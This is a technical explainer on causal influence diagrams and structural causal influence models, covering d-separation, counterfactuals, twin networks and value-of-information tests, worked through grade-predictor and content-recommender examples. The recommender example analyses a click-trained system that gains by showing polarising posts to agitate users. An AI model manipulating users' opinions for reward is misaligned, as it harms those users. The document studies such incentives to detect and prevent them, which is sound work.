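# Causal influence diagrams and the analysis of AI systems' incentives

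## Influence diagrams and their causal reading

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's choices, the quantities it tries to maximise and other relevant features of the world. Its arrows represent causal influence, or information that the agent has when it chooses. Researchers in AI safety use these diagrams to study incentives, meaning what a system could gain by learning about or changing some part of its surroundings. For example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks might get more reward by changing what its users believe. Researchers can often tell from the graph's structure whether such a gain is possible, without estimating any probabilities.

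Decision analysts began using influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make decisions. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues adopted them to study AI systems in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), and required every arrow to be causal. Everitt, Carey and colleagues revised and extended the theory in *Agent Incentives* (2021).

### Nodes, links and policies

Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* uses the example of someone who must put down a deposit on a holiday activity without knowing what the weather will be, but can look at a long-range forecast first. Weather and forecast are chance nodes, which the environment sets. The activity is a decision node, which the holidaymaker sets. Satisfaction is a utility node, which the holidaymaker wants to maximise. Arrows run from weather to forecast, from weather to satisfaction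 and from activity to satisfaction.

One more arrow runs from the forecast to the activity. Because it points into a decision, it is an information link, meaning that the holidaymaker will have seen the forecast before choosing. No arrow runs from weather to activity, because the holidaymaker can't observe the weather before choosing. A good choice depends on everything in the diagram, including how reliable the forecast is and how badly rain spoils a day at the beach, so Shachter warns against reading the arrows into a decision as a list of what the decision depends on.

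A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision. Suppose fair and wet weather are equally likely and the forecast is right 80% of the time, whichever weather is coming. A beach trip has a utility of 10 in fair weather and 0 in wet weather, and a museum trip has a utility of 6 in either. Always going to the beach then has an expected utility of 5, and always going to the museum has 6. The optimal policy is to go to the beach after a fair forecast and to the museum after a wet one. Its expected utility is 7, because the two forecasts are equally likely and the trips average 8 after a fair forecast and 6 after a wet one.

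The general definition works the same way. Call the nodes with arrows into $X$ its parents, and write $\mathrm{pa}_X$ for their values. Every node except the decision comes with a probability distribution $P(x \mid \mathrm{pa}_X)$. The decision node $D$ has none until the agent supplies a policy $\pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$. Multiplying all these together gives a joint distribution over the whole diagram, and the value of the policy is the expected sum of the utility nodes:

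$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{U} U \;\Big|\; \pi\Big]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the *graph*, which is only nodes and arrows, from the *model*, which is the graph with its probabilities filled in. This distinction matters in much of what follows because the hope is to draw conclusions from a graph that hold for every model sharing it.

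### From advising people to predicting systems

The Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute developed the first influence diagrams in 1973, while helping the US Defense Intelligence Agency decide whether to put more resources into intelligence on political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy write in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* that a member of the group named Miller devised the graphical convention and Ronald Howard named it. The usual tool at the time was the decision tree, which has a separate branch for every way events could unfold. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, the Gulf had too many scenarios for a tree. An influence diagram needs only ten nodes to represent ten yes-or-no variables, whereas a decision tree needs 1,024 paths.

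Howard and James Matheson described the method in a 1981 technical report, which a journal later published as *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005). They present the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can follow. Analysts at first solved each diagram by converting it into a decision tree. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) introduced an algorithm that finds the optimal policy directly from the diagram.

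All of this was meant to help people make hard decisions. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, thought the diagrams worked best when they engaged non-expert clients and gave them some insight into the problem, and considered computing the best action secondary.

Everitt and colleagues use influence diagrams to analyse a decision-maker rather than to advise one. They draw the decision problem faced by a machine learning system that is being trained to maximise an objective, and ask what an optimal policy would do. Training searches for the policy, so the diagram is for the people affected by the result. In cognitive science, Jern and Kemp in 2011 and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2015 had already used causal versions of influence diagrams to model human decisions. The approach suits machine learning better, because whoever trains a model knows its objective and its inputs, while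 an outsider may never find out what a university's admissions office is really after. According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, a CID specifies the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment and the limits on its information, and for a trained system much of this follows from the design.

Using influence diagrams to predict a system's behavior, rather than to advise a decision-maker, requires two assumptions. The first is that the system will find the optimal policy, which an adviser could simply recommend. Everitt and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. The second is that the system's picture of its environment matches the diagram. In decision analysis the probabilities are the client's own beliefs,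 whereas the arrows in a CID are claims about the actual environment. A system that has learned a mistaken picture of its environment may act on that picture instead. The 2019 paper lists this too among its limitations.

### Two running examples

Everitt and colleagues return throughout their paper to a grade predictor and a content recommender, and both will come up again here.

A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and help decide whom to admit. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and training rewards it for accuracy. In this imagined cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the high school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The university wants accurate predictions that do not treat applicants differently by race or gender.

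The recommender chooses posts to show to a user, and training rewards it for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. Posts also affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The designers want posts that fit the user's interests, and do not want polarising content that makes the user's clicks more predictable. The short form of the diagram has three nodes, with the paths posts → opinion → clicks and posts → clicks. The fuller form separates the user's original opinions from their opinions after seeing the posts, and adds the system's model of the user.

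| | Grade predictor | Content recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Decision node | predicted grade | posts to show |
| Utility node | accuracy | clicks |
| Information links | gender → predicted grade; high school → predicted grade | model of user opinions → posts |
| Arrows among chance nodes | race → high school → education → grade | original opinions → model of user opinions; original opinions → influenced opinions |
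| Arrows out of the decision | predicted grade → accuracy | posts → influenced opinions; posts → clicks |
| Other arrows into utility | grade → accuracy | influenced opinions → clicks |

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones in the table. There is no arrow from race to the predicted grade, because the model never sees an applicant's race. Leaving out an arrow from the predicted grade to the actual grade means assuming that the prediction does not affect the student's later performance.

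### Reading dependence from the graph

An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every edge has a direction and no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. The descendants of a node $X$ are the nodes reachable from $X$ by following arrows.

Two variables can carry information about each other without an arrow between them, depending on what else is known. The general rule for when they do is called d-separation. According to Bielza and colleagues, AI researchers who had little contact with decision analysts in the early 1980s developed it for their own probabilistic graphs. The rule rests on three small patterns, and Shachter gives an everyday example of each.

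- **Chain:** yesterday's share price → today's → tomorrow's. Yesterday's price is informative about tomorrow's, but in this model it adds nothing for someone who knows today's.
- **Fork:** first spin ← bias of the coin → second spin. A run of heads suggests a biased coin and so more heads to come. For someone who already knows the bias, earlier spins are useless.
- **Collider:** cold → sneezing ← cat allergy. Having a cold normally says nothing about having an allergy. Once a visitor to a friend's house starts sneezing, though, ruling out a cold makes the allergy more likely.

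Knowing the middle node therefore blocks a chain or a fork, and opens a collider. Let $Z$ be the set of known variables. $Z$ blocks a path between $X$ and $Y$, whichever way its arrows point, if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in $Z$, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path, $X$ and $Y$ are d-separated given $Z$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$. Otherwise they are d-connected.

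Shachter's sneezing visitor also notices scratches on the furniture, which gives a longer path to try the rule on:

scratches ← cat → cat allergy → sneezing ← cold

Before any sneezing, the collider blocks the path, and scratched furniture is no evidence about colds. After the sneeze, the path is open. The scratches make a cat more likely, which makes an allergy more likely, and an allergy would explain the sneezing, so a cold becomes less likely. If the visitor then learns for certain whether the allergy is present, the chain through it is blocked and the scratches are again no evidence about colds.

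Everitt and colleagues recall two established results. If two variables are d-separated by $Z$, they are independent given $Z$ in every model with that graph. If they are d-connected, they are dependent in at least one such model, but not necessarily in all of them. For example, suppose a game pays a prize when two fair coins match. Both coins have arrows to the prize, but seeing only one coin leaves the chance of winning at one half. A graph can therefore prove that two variables are independent, but can show only that they might be dependent. The graphical tests for incentives have the same asymmetry.

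### Why the arrows have to be causal

D-separation concerns what we can learn about one variable from another. To answer questions about influence, we also need to know what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside the model. Such a change is called an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$. It replaces whatever normally determines $X$ with the fixed value $x$, which removes the arrows into $X$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) uses interventions to define causation, saying that one event causes another if changing the first from outside would also change the second.

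Shachter shows the difference with a fuel gauge. A full tank makes the gauge read full and lets the mission succeed, so the causal graph is gauge ← tank → mission. The graph gauge → tank → mission fits any data equally well, because the two graphs have the same independences. Either graph works for someone who only reads the gauge, but they give opposite answers about the effect of tampering with it, since the second implies that forcing the gauge to read full would fill the tank. The reading is evidence about the tank, so $P(\text{full tank} \mid \text{gauge} = \text{full})$ is high, but $P(\text{full tank} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{gauge} = \text{full}))$ is the prior probability of a full tank.

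Older influence diagrams were only partly causal. In the 1990s, Heckerman and Shachter required everything a decision affects to be a descendant of that decision, but they did not require the other arrows to be causal. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows that this is too weak for studying incentives, using two cases that also apply to the running examples. In the first, suppose the posts completely determine the user's opinion. A diagram with arrows from posts to opinion and from posts to clicks, but none from opinion to clicks, then matches the real system's statistics under every policy and meets Heckerman and Shachter's requirement. However, it omits the path by which the recommender gets clicks through changing opinions. The second case reverses an arrow upstream of the decision. An arrow from high school to race fits admissions data as well as one from race to high school, but in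 the reversed graph a change of race would not change the high school, so it could not affect the predicted grade.

Heckerman and Shachter objected that it is not always clear what it means to intervene on an arbitrary variable, such as a person's sex. They preferred to add an explicit decision node for each intervention, so that the modeller has to say what is being done. CIDs allow interventions on any node without this step. This is convenient, and it seems harmless for variables such as opinions or clicks. The objection still has some force for race in the grade predictor, since changing an entry on a form is a very different intervention from changing a person's upbringing.

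### Learning problems as diagrams

The grade predictor is a case of supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a label from examples. The inputs have information links to the prediction, and the utility node has the prediction and the true label as parents. Carey and colleagues use the negative squared error as the utility, $U = -(\hat{Y} - Y)^2$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $Y$ the label. The policy is the trained model, a function from inputs to predictions. The diagram also needs an arrow from the prediction to the label if people's use of the prediction can affect the label. For example, traders can act on predictions of share prices and so change the prices, and a respected system's forecast of a company's bankruptcy could help cause it.

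In reinforcement learning, an agent acts repeatedly and training adjusts it to collect more reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. Everitt and colleagues draw a single step with four nodes. Arrows run from the first state $S_1$ and the action $A_1$ to the second state $S_2$, and from $S_2$ to the reward $R_2$. An information link $S_1 \to A_1$ means that the agent sees the state before acting. Longer processes repeat the pattern, with one utility node for each reward. These diagrams have one state node per time step, whereas textbooks often draw MDPs with a node for every possible state. A game with a million positions and ten moves therefore needs only ten or eleven state nodes.

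Solving for the optimal policy assumes that the agent knows the probabilities, which a learning agent does not know at the start. Everitt and colleagues handle this by adding a chance node $\Theta$ for the unknown rules of the environment. $\Theta$ has arrows to the states but no information link to any action, and the model includes a prior distribution over its values. In the plain MDP, $S_1$ is d-separated from $S_3$ given $S_2$ and the next action, so it provides no further information about $S_3$. Adding $\Theta$ creates the path $S_1 \to S_2 \leftarrow \Theta \to S_3$, which is open because the agent has observed the collider $S_2$ but not $\Theta$. Earlier states can therefore help the agent predict later ones, so each action in a learning agent's diagram has information links from everything observed so far.

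The main results on incentives are for diagrams with one decision, while an MDP has many. Everitt and colleagues point out that a single decision still covers supervised learning, one-off choices made after seeing some context, and the choice of a whole policy for an MDP. In the last case, the policy becomes the decision node, with arrows to all the actions, and the actions become chance nodes. This change matters when a human can override the agent's actions, because the agent then fully controls only its policy.

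## Structural causal influence models and counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A graph with a probability distribution at each node is enough to find an optimal policy and to predict the effect of an intervention, but not to answer a counterfactual, because two models with the same graph and probabilities can give different answers.

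*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) illustrates this with a party. Bob comes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight both are absent. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If Bob misses Ann's parties only because he is sometimes ill or busy, the answer is 90%. If he misses them only because he is sometimes angry with Ann and then does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%. An angry Bob would have come tonight, so his absence shows that he isn't angry and would have come if Ann had.

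### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM), a framework due to Judea Pearl, records the mechanism that the probabilities leave out. Each variable $V$ gets a function in place of a distribution, and all the randomness moves into background factors:

$$V = f_V(\mathrm{pa}_V, \varepsilon_V)$$

Here $\varepsilon_V$ stands for everything outside the model that affects $V$. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give the example of a patient's DNA, which affects how well a drug works even if the physician has no access to it. Finally, the model has a probability distribution $P$ over the background factors. A setting $\varepsilon$ gives a value to every background factor, and the functions then determine every variable in turn. The probability of an event is the total probability of the settings in which it happens.

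In Bob's case, the background factor selects one of four functions: always come, never come, do as Ann does, or do the opposite. Describing how often he comes with and without her takes two numbers, but giving the probabilities of the four functions takes three. This gap grows quickly, because a variable with $r$ values, whose parents can take $q$ combinations of values, has $r^q$ possible functions. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, call the task of assessing their probabilities "formidable". Incentive analysis mostly avoids this task because its graphical tests cover every choice of functions at once.

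Everitt and colleagues require the background factors to be independent of one another, so the model can't have hidden common causes. If breaking news both agitates users and makes them click more, the model must include the news as a node. Bareinboim and colleagues use a looser definition, in which one background factor can be an input to several functions.

In an SCM, the intervention $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$ replaces $f_X$ with the constant $x$, whereas a soft intervention replaces $f_X$ with a different function of the same inputs.

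### Leaving the decision open

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, combined SCMs and influence diagrams into the structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim"). A SCIM is a CID with background factors, a distribution over them, and a function for every node except the decision. The agent supplies the missing function by choosing a policy, $D = \pi(\mathrm{pa}_D, \varepsilon_D)$, where the decision's own background factor allows the policy to randomise. Adding a policy $\pi$ to a SCIM $\mathcal{M}$ produces an ordinary SCM, $\mathcal{M}_\pi$. The policy and the values of the background factors together determine every variable, so the standard definitions of interventions and counterfactuals apply. Most of the theory concerns a single decision, but *Human Control* (2023) uses a version with several, in which a policy consists of one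 rule for each decision.

Philip Dawid informally described much the same object in 2002, calling it a "functional influence diagram". Everitt and colleagues preferred "structural causal influence model" because the term "structural causal model" (SCM) is more common than "functional model".

A SCIM differs from an SCM mainly in leaving the decision node without a function, whereas an SCM gives actions functions too. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a physician gives the better of two treatments only to the oldest patients, none of whom recover, so the records make it look worse. Their model represents the physician's habit as a function, which an AI system that took over the prescribing would replace. A SCIM starts without such a function because its purpose is to compare the policies an agent could adopt.

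### The recommender in numbers

In the short form of the content recommender, suppose that a post is either polarising or apolitical, and that the user is either agitated or calm after seeing it. A polarising post agitates the user with probability 0.8, and an apolitical post never does. The probability of a click depends on both the post and the user's state:

| | Agitated user | Calm user |
|---|---|---|
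| Polarising post | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Apolitical post | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Two ten-sided dice can turn these probabilities into functions. The user becomes agitated if the post is polarising and the opinion die $\varepsilon_O$ shows 8 or less. The user clicks if the click die $\varepsilon_U$ shows at most 9, 3, 6 or 5, depending on which of the four cells applies.

The potential response $W_x$ is the value that a variable $W$ would take under $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$. Suppose that the opinion die shows 4 and the click die shows 7. A polarising post would agitate this user and get a click, because 7 is below the threshold of 9. An apolitical post would leave the user calm and get no click, because 7 is above the threshold of 5. Averaging over all the rolls gives the expected clicks for each post:

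$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{polarising}}] = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{apolitical}}] = 0.5$$

The recommender observes nothing before choosing in this version, so its optimal policy is always to show the polarising post.

The post affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinion. Separating the two effects takes a nested counterfactual, in which the value forced on one variable is itself a potential response. Carey and colleagues introduce the idea with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results partly by changing attendance. They consider how students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. For the recommender, the definition is

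$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon)$$

To compute it for a given roll of the dice, first find the opinion that post $d$ would have produced. Then force the user to have that opinion, while the recommender still shows the post its policy selects. If the policy selects the polarising post and $d$ is the apolitical one, the user is calm in every setting and clicks with probability 0.3. The same calculation for the other combinations gives these expected clicks:

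| Post the user sees | Opinion as a polarising post would leave it | Opinion as an apolitical post would leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Polarising | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Apolitical | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Most of the polarising post's clicks therefore depend on its effect on the user's opinion, the kind of dependence that an instrumental control incentive captures. A recommender trained on the right-hand column would choose the apolitical post.

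### Actual and hypothetical worlds in one graph

Those four figures are averages over all users. A counterfactual can also concern a user whose behavior is already known. For example, we can ask whether a user who saw a polarising post and clicked on it would also have clicked if shown an apolitical one instead.

The calculation first updates the probabilities of the background factors given what happened, then changes the post, and finally works out the result. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) identifies the first step as the difference between a counterfactual and an intervention, since an intervention leaves the distribution of the background factors unchanged. In the dice model, 78% of users click on the polarising post. For 46% of all users, the click die is also low enough for a click on the apolitical post ($0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.3$). The probability that a user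 who clicked on the polarising post would have clicked on the apolitical one is therefore $0.46 / 0.78$, or about 0.59.

If we replace the click die with four independent dice, one for each combination of post and mood, every probability in both tables stays the same. But a click on the polarising post no longer gives any information about the die for apolitical posts and calm users, so the answer falls to 0.5. As in the example with Bob, the answer depends on the functions as well as the probabilities.

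Balke and Pearl showed how to do the calculation in one graph, now known as a twin network. It has two copies of the model, one for the actual world and one for the hypothetical world, which share a single set of background factors. In the recommender's twin network, $\varepsilon_O$ has arrows to opinion and opinion\*, and $\varepsilon_U$ has arrows to clicks and clicks\*, where the stars mark the hypothetical copies. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) sets out the procedure, which is to remove any arrows into the variable to be changed in the hypothetical copy, set its value, enter the evidence in the actual copy, and run ordinary probabilistic inference. The evidence reaches the hypothetical world through the shared factors, for example along the fork clicks ← $\varepsilon_U$ → clicks\*.

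Heckerman and Shachter built a similar graph in the same year. In their example, a non-smoker with a good diet and no lung cancer wonders how likely the disease would have been if they had smoked and eaten badly. The graph includes second copies of only the variables that the person's decisions could affect. The person's genes appear once because they are the same in both worlds.

Some comparisons need more than two worlds. Comparing the 0.78, the 0.5 and the 0.3 for a single user, for example, takes three copies of the click node. Shpitser and Pearl, in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2007), describe a generalisation called the parallel worlds graph, which has one copy of the model for each world. The extra worlds make exact inference harder only to a limited extent. Its difficulty depends on the graph's treewidth, a measure of how densely the graph's parts are interconnected. *On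 the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that if the original graph has treewidth $w$, the graph for $N$ worlds has treewidth at most $N(w+1) - 1$, which is $2w + 1$ for a twin network.

A more basic objection is that nobody can observe a counterfactual. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* concludes that counterfactuals are unfalsifiable. In the recommender's case, no experiment can show the same user each post first, so click data can't settle whether there is one click die or four. Researchers also disagree about whether SCMs are the right foundation. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that an ordinary probability model covering both worlds can serve the same purpose, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) rejects Pearl's claim that functional models provide a complete theory of counterfactuals. These objections matter most for verdicts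 about individual cases and less for conclusions drawn from the graph, which hold whichever functions are correct.

### Why matching probabilities are not enough

Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 paper already used the term "causal influence diagram", but in a weaker sense. They saw that independence alone was a poor guide to causation. Someone who bets on a fair coin wins half the time whatever the bet, so an ordinary influence diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning. Yet for any given toss, changing the bet changes whether they win. Heckerman and Shachter required everything a decision affects to be its descendant in the diagram, so the modeller must add that arrow. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), they argued that causation should be relative to the available decisions. For example, someone might believe that changing a person's sex would affect their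 risk of breast cancer if it were done to the chromosomes at conception, but not if it were done by an operation at birth.

Everitt and colleagues' two counterexamples to this requirement are easy to check once the models have functions. For the recommender, suppose that polarising posts always agitate users, apolitical posts never do, and users click exactly when agitated. In the rival model, which has no arrow from opinion to clicks, users click exactly when the post is polarising. Post, opinion and clicks are perfectly correlated in both models, so the two models have the same joint distribution under every policy. But if someone calms a user who is looking at a polarising post, the click disappears in the first model and remains in the second. The recommender therefore gains from agitating users only in the first model. Reversing the arrow between race and school in the grade predictor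 gives a similar result, since the two versions have the same joint distributions but differ in what an intervention on race would change.

Heckerman and Shachter handled counterfactuals with a form of influence diagram named after Ronald Howard, in which every variable that a decision affects is a deterministic function of its parents. Everitt and colleagues found this form inadequate for defining response incentives because it supports counterfactuals only downstream of decisions, and the variables a decision responds to are upstream.

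### What a model has and what a graph admits

An incentive is a property of a SCIM, which specifies functions and probabilities as well as a graph. The recommender above *has* an incentive to influence opinion. Suppose instead that users click on polarising posts with probability 0.9 and on apolitical ones with probability 0.5, whatever their opinions. The graph can stay the same, because a function may ignore one of its inputs, but the recommender no longer gains anything by influencing opinion. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one SCIM with that graph has it, so the recommender's graph admits this incentive even though the second model lacks it. Carey and colleagues (2020) called such a graph "compatible with" the incentive.

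A graphical criterion is a test that uses only the nodes and arrows. It is *sound* if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is *complete* if, whenever it does not rule out the incentive, some model with that graph has it. A soundness proof must cover every choice of functions. For example, if no path along the arrows leads from the decision to a variable, changing the decision does not change that variable in any setting of any model. A completeness proof needs only one suitable model for each graph, and Everitt and colleagues show how to construct one.

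Completeness means that no test using only the graph could rule out more incentives. An incentive that the graph allows may still be unlikely or weak, since the model in the proof may look nothing like the real system. Finding out whether a particular recommender has the incentive requires estimating quantities like the 0.78 and the 0.3. Ruling out an incentive requires no such estimates, but it does depend on the diagram not omitting any real arrows. Extra arrows don't invalidate the result, because a variable's function can ignore some of the parents shown in the diagram.

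## Value of information: what an agent gains from observing

The value of information of a variable is how much an agent's best achievable utility rises if the agent can observe that variable before deciding. Ronald Howard defined it in 1966. In the holiday example, the best policy has an expected utility of 6 without the forecast and 7 with it, so the forecast is worth 1. Decision analysts call an observation *material* if losing it would lower the best achievable utility.

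Materiality applies to what the agent already sees. Value of information extends the idea to variables that it doesn't see. Let $V^*$ be the value of an optimal policy. For a decision $D$ and a variable $X$, compare the model that has an information link from $X$ to $D$ with the same model without one:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = V^*_{X \to D} - V^*_{X \not\to D}$$

Adding the link to $D$ requires no new probabilities, because a decision node has none of its own. The definition excludes descendants of $D$, because a link from a descendant back to $D$ would create a cycle. For example, a person can't observe how much they enjoyed a trip before choosing whether to take it.

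The value of an observation depends on what else the agent observes. Knowing the weather for certain raises the holidaymaker's expected utility to 8, so this knowledge is worth 2 to someone with no forecast and 1 to someone who has one. The forecast is worth nothing to someone who already knows the weather.

### The grade predictor in numbers

Suppose a model predicts whether an applicant will get a high or a low grade, and scores 1 if it is right. A student from a good high school gets a high grade with probability 0.8, and a student from a weak school with probability 0.3. There are two racial groups of equal size, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second attend good schools, so half of all applicants do.

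| What the model sees | Best predictions | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or gender only | High for everyone | 0.55 |
| Race | High for the first group, low for the second | 0.60 |
| School | High for good schools, low for weak ones | 0.75 |
| School and race | Same as for school alone | 0.75 |

The figure for race comes from averaging over schools. Students in the first group get high grades with probability $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.65$, and students in the second with probability 0.45. The best predictions are therefore high grades for the first group, which is right for 65% of its students, and low grades for the second, which is right for 55%.

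The value of information of race is zero if the model observes the school and 0.05 if it doesn't, so hiding the school makes any other input that correlates with race useful to the model. Gender has no value of information in either case. Whether it is fair to use the school at all is a separate question.

Observing education would also have value, although the model never does so. Suppose that six in seven students at good schools get a good education, compared with one in seven at weak schools, and that the probability of a high grade is 0.9 after a good education and 0.2 after a poor one. These figures reproduce the 0.8 and 0.3 above. A model that observed the quality of each student's education would reach an accuracy of 0.85, which is 0.10 higher than if it observed only the school.

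### The graphical test

Some of the zeros above don't depend on the numbers, and the graph is enough to find them. First add an information link from $X$ to the decision, if there isn't one already. Then check whether $X$ is d-connected to any utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations. If it is not, $X$ is a *nonrequisite* observation:

$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}_D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

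Here $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the set of observations and $U^D$ is the set of utility nodes that descend from $D$. Otherwise $X$ is *requisite*. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a diagram with one decision admits value of information for $X$ if and only if $X$ is requisite once the link from $X$ to $D$ is added.

The decision $D$ is treated as known because every observation has a path to utility through $D$. That path exists only because the agent can react to what it observes. Conditioning on $D$ blocks it but leaves the paths that carry information about which choice is better. Utility nodes that the decision can't affect are excluded, because learning about them gives the agent no reason to choose differently.

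In the grade predictor, race connects to accuracy along race → high school → education → grade → accuracy. Observing the school blocks this path, so the test rules out any value in also observing race. If the school is hidden, the path is open. Gender has no path to accuracy except through the prediction, so observing it has no value in any model with this graph. The result for race depends on the diagram having no arrow from race to education. If teachers treated pupils of different races differently within the same school, the diagram would need that arrow, and the test would no longer rule race out.

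Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test in their 2019 paper with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system can't observe. It observes a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that the tracker computes from the step count alone. The step count is requisite because physical activity affects both it and fitness, forming the fork step count ← physical activity → fitness. The distance estimate is nonrequisite because it depends on physical activity only through the step count, which the system already observes. Physical activity admits value of information, so the system could gain from measuring it better.

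The test for value of information does not need causal arrows, unlike the tests for influence. For example, reversing the arrow between race and high school turns a chain into a fork, but observing the high school blocks the path in both cases. The utility nodes still need the right parents, and *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for placing these nodes.

### Why one direction is harder to prove

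Soundness follows from d-separation. If $X$ is nonrequisite, then in every model with that graph, $X$ is independent of downstream utility, given the decision and the other observations. The expected utility of each option then does not depend on $X$, so some optimal policy ignores $X$. Several researchers had proved this by 2001.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can ignore all its nonrequisite observations at once without lowering its best achievable utility. This is less obvious than being able to ignore any one of them, because observations can be redundant individually but not together. Suppose that the predictor has two error-free records of each student's school. Losing one doesn't affect its accuracy, but losing both lowers it by 0.20. The graphical test avoids this problem by classing both records as requisite, since in another model with the same graph one record might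 correct mistakes in the other. Removing the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction*, which the tests for several other incentives also use.

Completeness is harder to prove, because information about utility does not always have value. If the grade predictor sees only one record of the school, and that record is right 80% of the time, race becomes informative. A student whose record shows a weak school gets a high grade with probability 0.40 overall, but with probability 0.48 if they belong to the first group. Both probabilities are below one half, so the best prediction is still a low grade. Race doesn't change the best prediction for students with a good school on record either, so the value of observing it is exactly zero. If the record is right only 70% of the time, the corresponding probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55. The best prediction then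 depends on race, and observing it is worth about 0.02.

D-connection guarantees only dependence, so the proof needs a model in which observing $X$ raises the best achievable utility. In the simplest such model, the agent must say how a coin landed. It always scores 1 if it sees the coin and averages 0.5 if it doesn't.

The coin is not enough when the path from $X$ to utility passes through colliders, as in this case, where the agent also observes $O$:

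$$X \leftarrow S \rightarrow O \leftarrow T \rightarrow U$$

For this path, Everitt and colleagues' construction makes $S$ and $T$ independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. It sets $X = S$ and $O = S \cdot T$, and rewards the agent with $U = D \cdot T$, so the agent does best by choosing $D = T$. $O$ shows only whether $S$ and $T$ have the same sign, so neither $O$ nor $X$ alone gives any information about $T$. Their product equals $T$, so the agent earns 1 if it sees both, but 0 on average without $X$. Longer paths need one such product for each collider.

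An earlier attempt at a completeness proof, in Nielsen and Jensen's *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (1999), missed this step. Nielsen and Jensen wanted to find out which past observations each decision needs, so that a computer could solve large influence diagrams with smaller tables. Their rule counts an observation as required if it is d-connected to a relevant utility given everything observed so far. But that set includes the observation itself, and conditioning on a variable blocks every path from it, so taken literally the rule would exclude even the high school in the grade predictor. This looks like a slip that is easy to fix. The more serious problem is that the proof treats an observation as required whenever it changes the probabilities of the variables that determine utility. In the example with the 80% record, race changes those probabilities, but observing it has no value.

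Everitt and colleagues proved both directions in their 2019 preprint. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim independently proved completeness in 2020, as did Lee and Bareinboim.

### Several decisions

Many agents act more than once and don't always remember what they saw. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, describe a pig breeder whose vet tests each pig for a disease once a month and then decides whether to treat it. The breeder keeps no records of individual pigs, so each decision has an information link only from that month's test. Traditional influence diagrams assume that the decision-maker forgets nothing. Nilsson and Lauritzen drop this assumption and let a decision depend only on variables with an explicit link to it.

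Forgetting makes it hard to analyse decisions one at a time. The best rule for the third month depends on how readily the vet treated pigs in the first two, because earlier treatment changes how far to trust a positive test now. A diagram is *soluble* if this never happens, meaning that the decisions have some order in which the best rule for each one doesn't depend on the rules for those before it. To test for this, give each decision $D_i$ an extra parent $\Pi_i$ that represents its rule. The diagram is soluble if, for some ordering and every $i$,

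$$\Pi_{<i} \perp U^{D_i} \mid \mathrm{Pa}_{D_i} \cup \{D_i\}$$

where $\Pi_{<i}$ stands for all the earlier rules. An agent that forgets nothing always has a soluble diagram, and so do some forgetful agents. Solving a soluble diagram means finding the best rule for the last decision, treating that decision as a chance node from then on, and working backwards.

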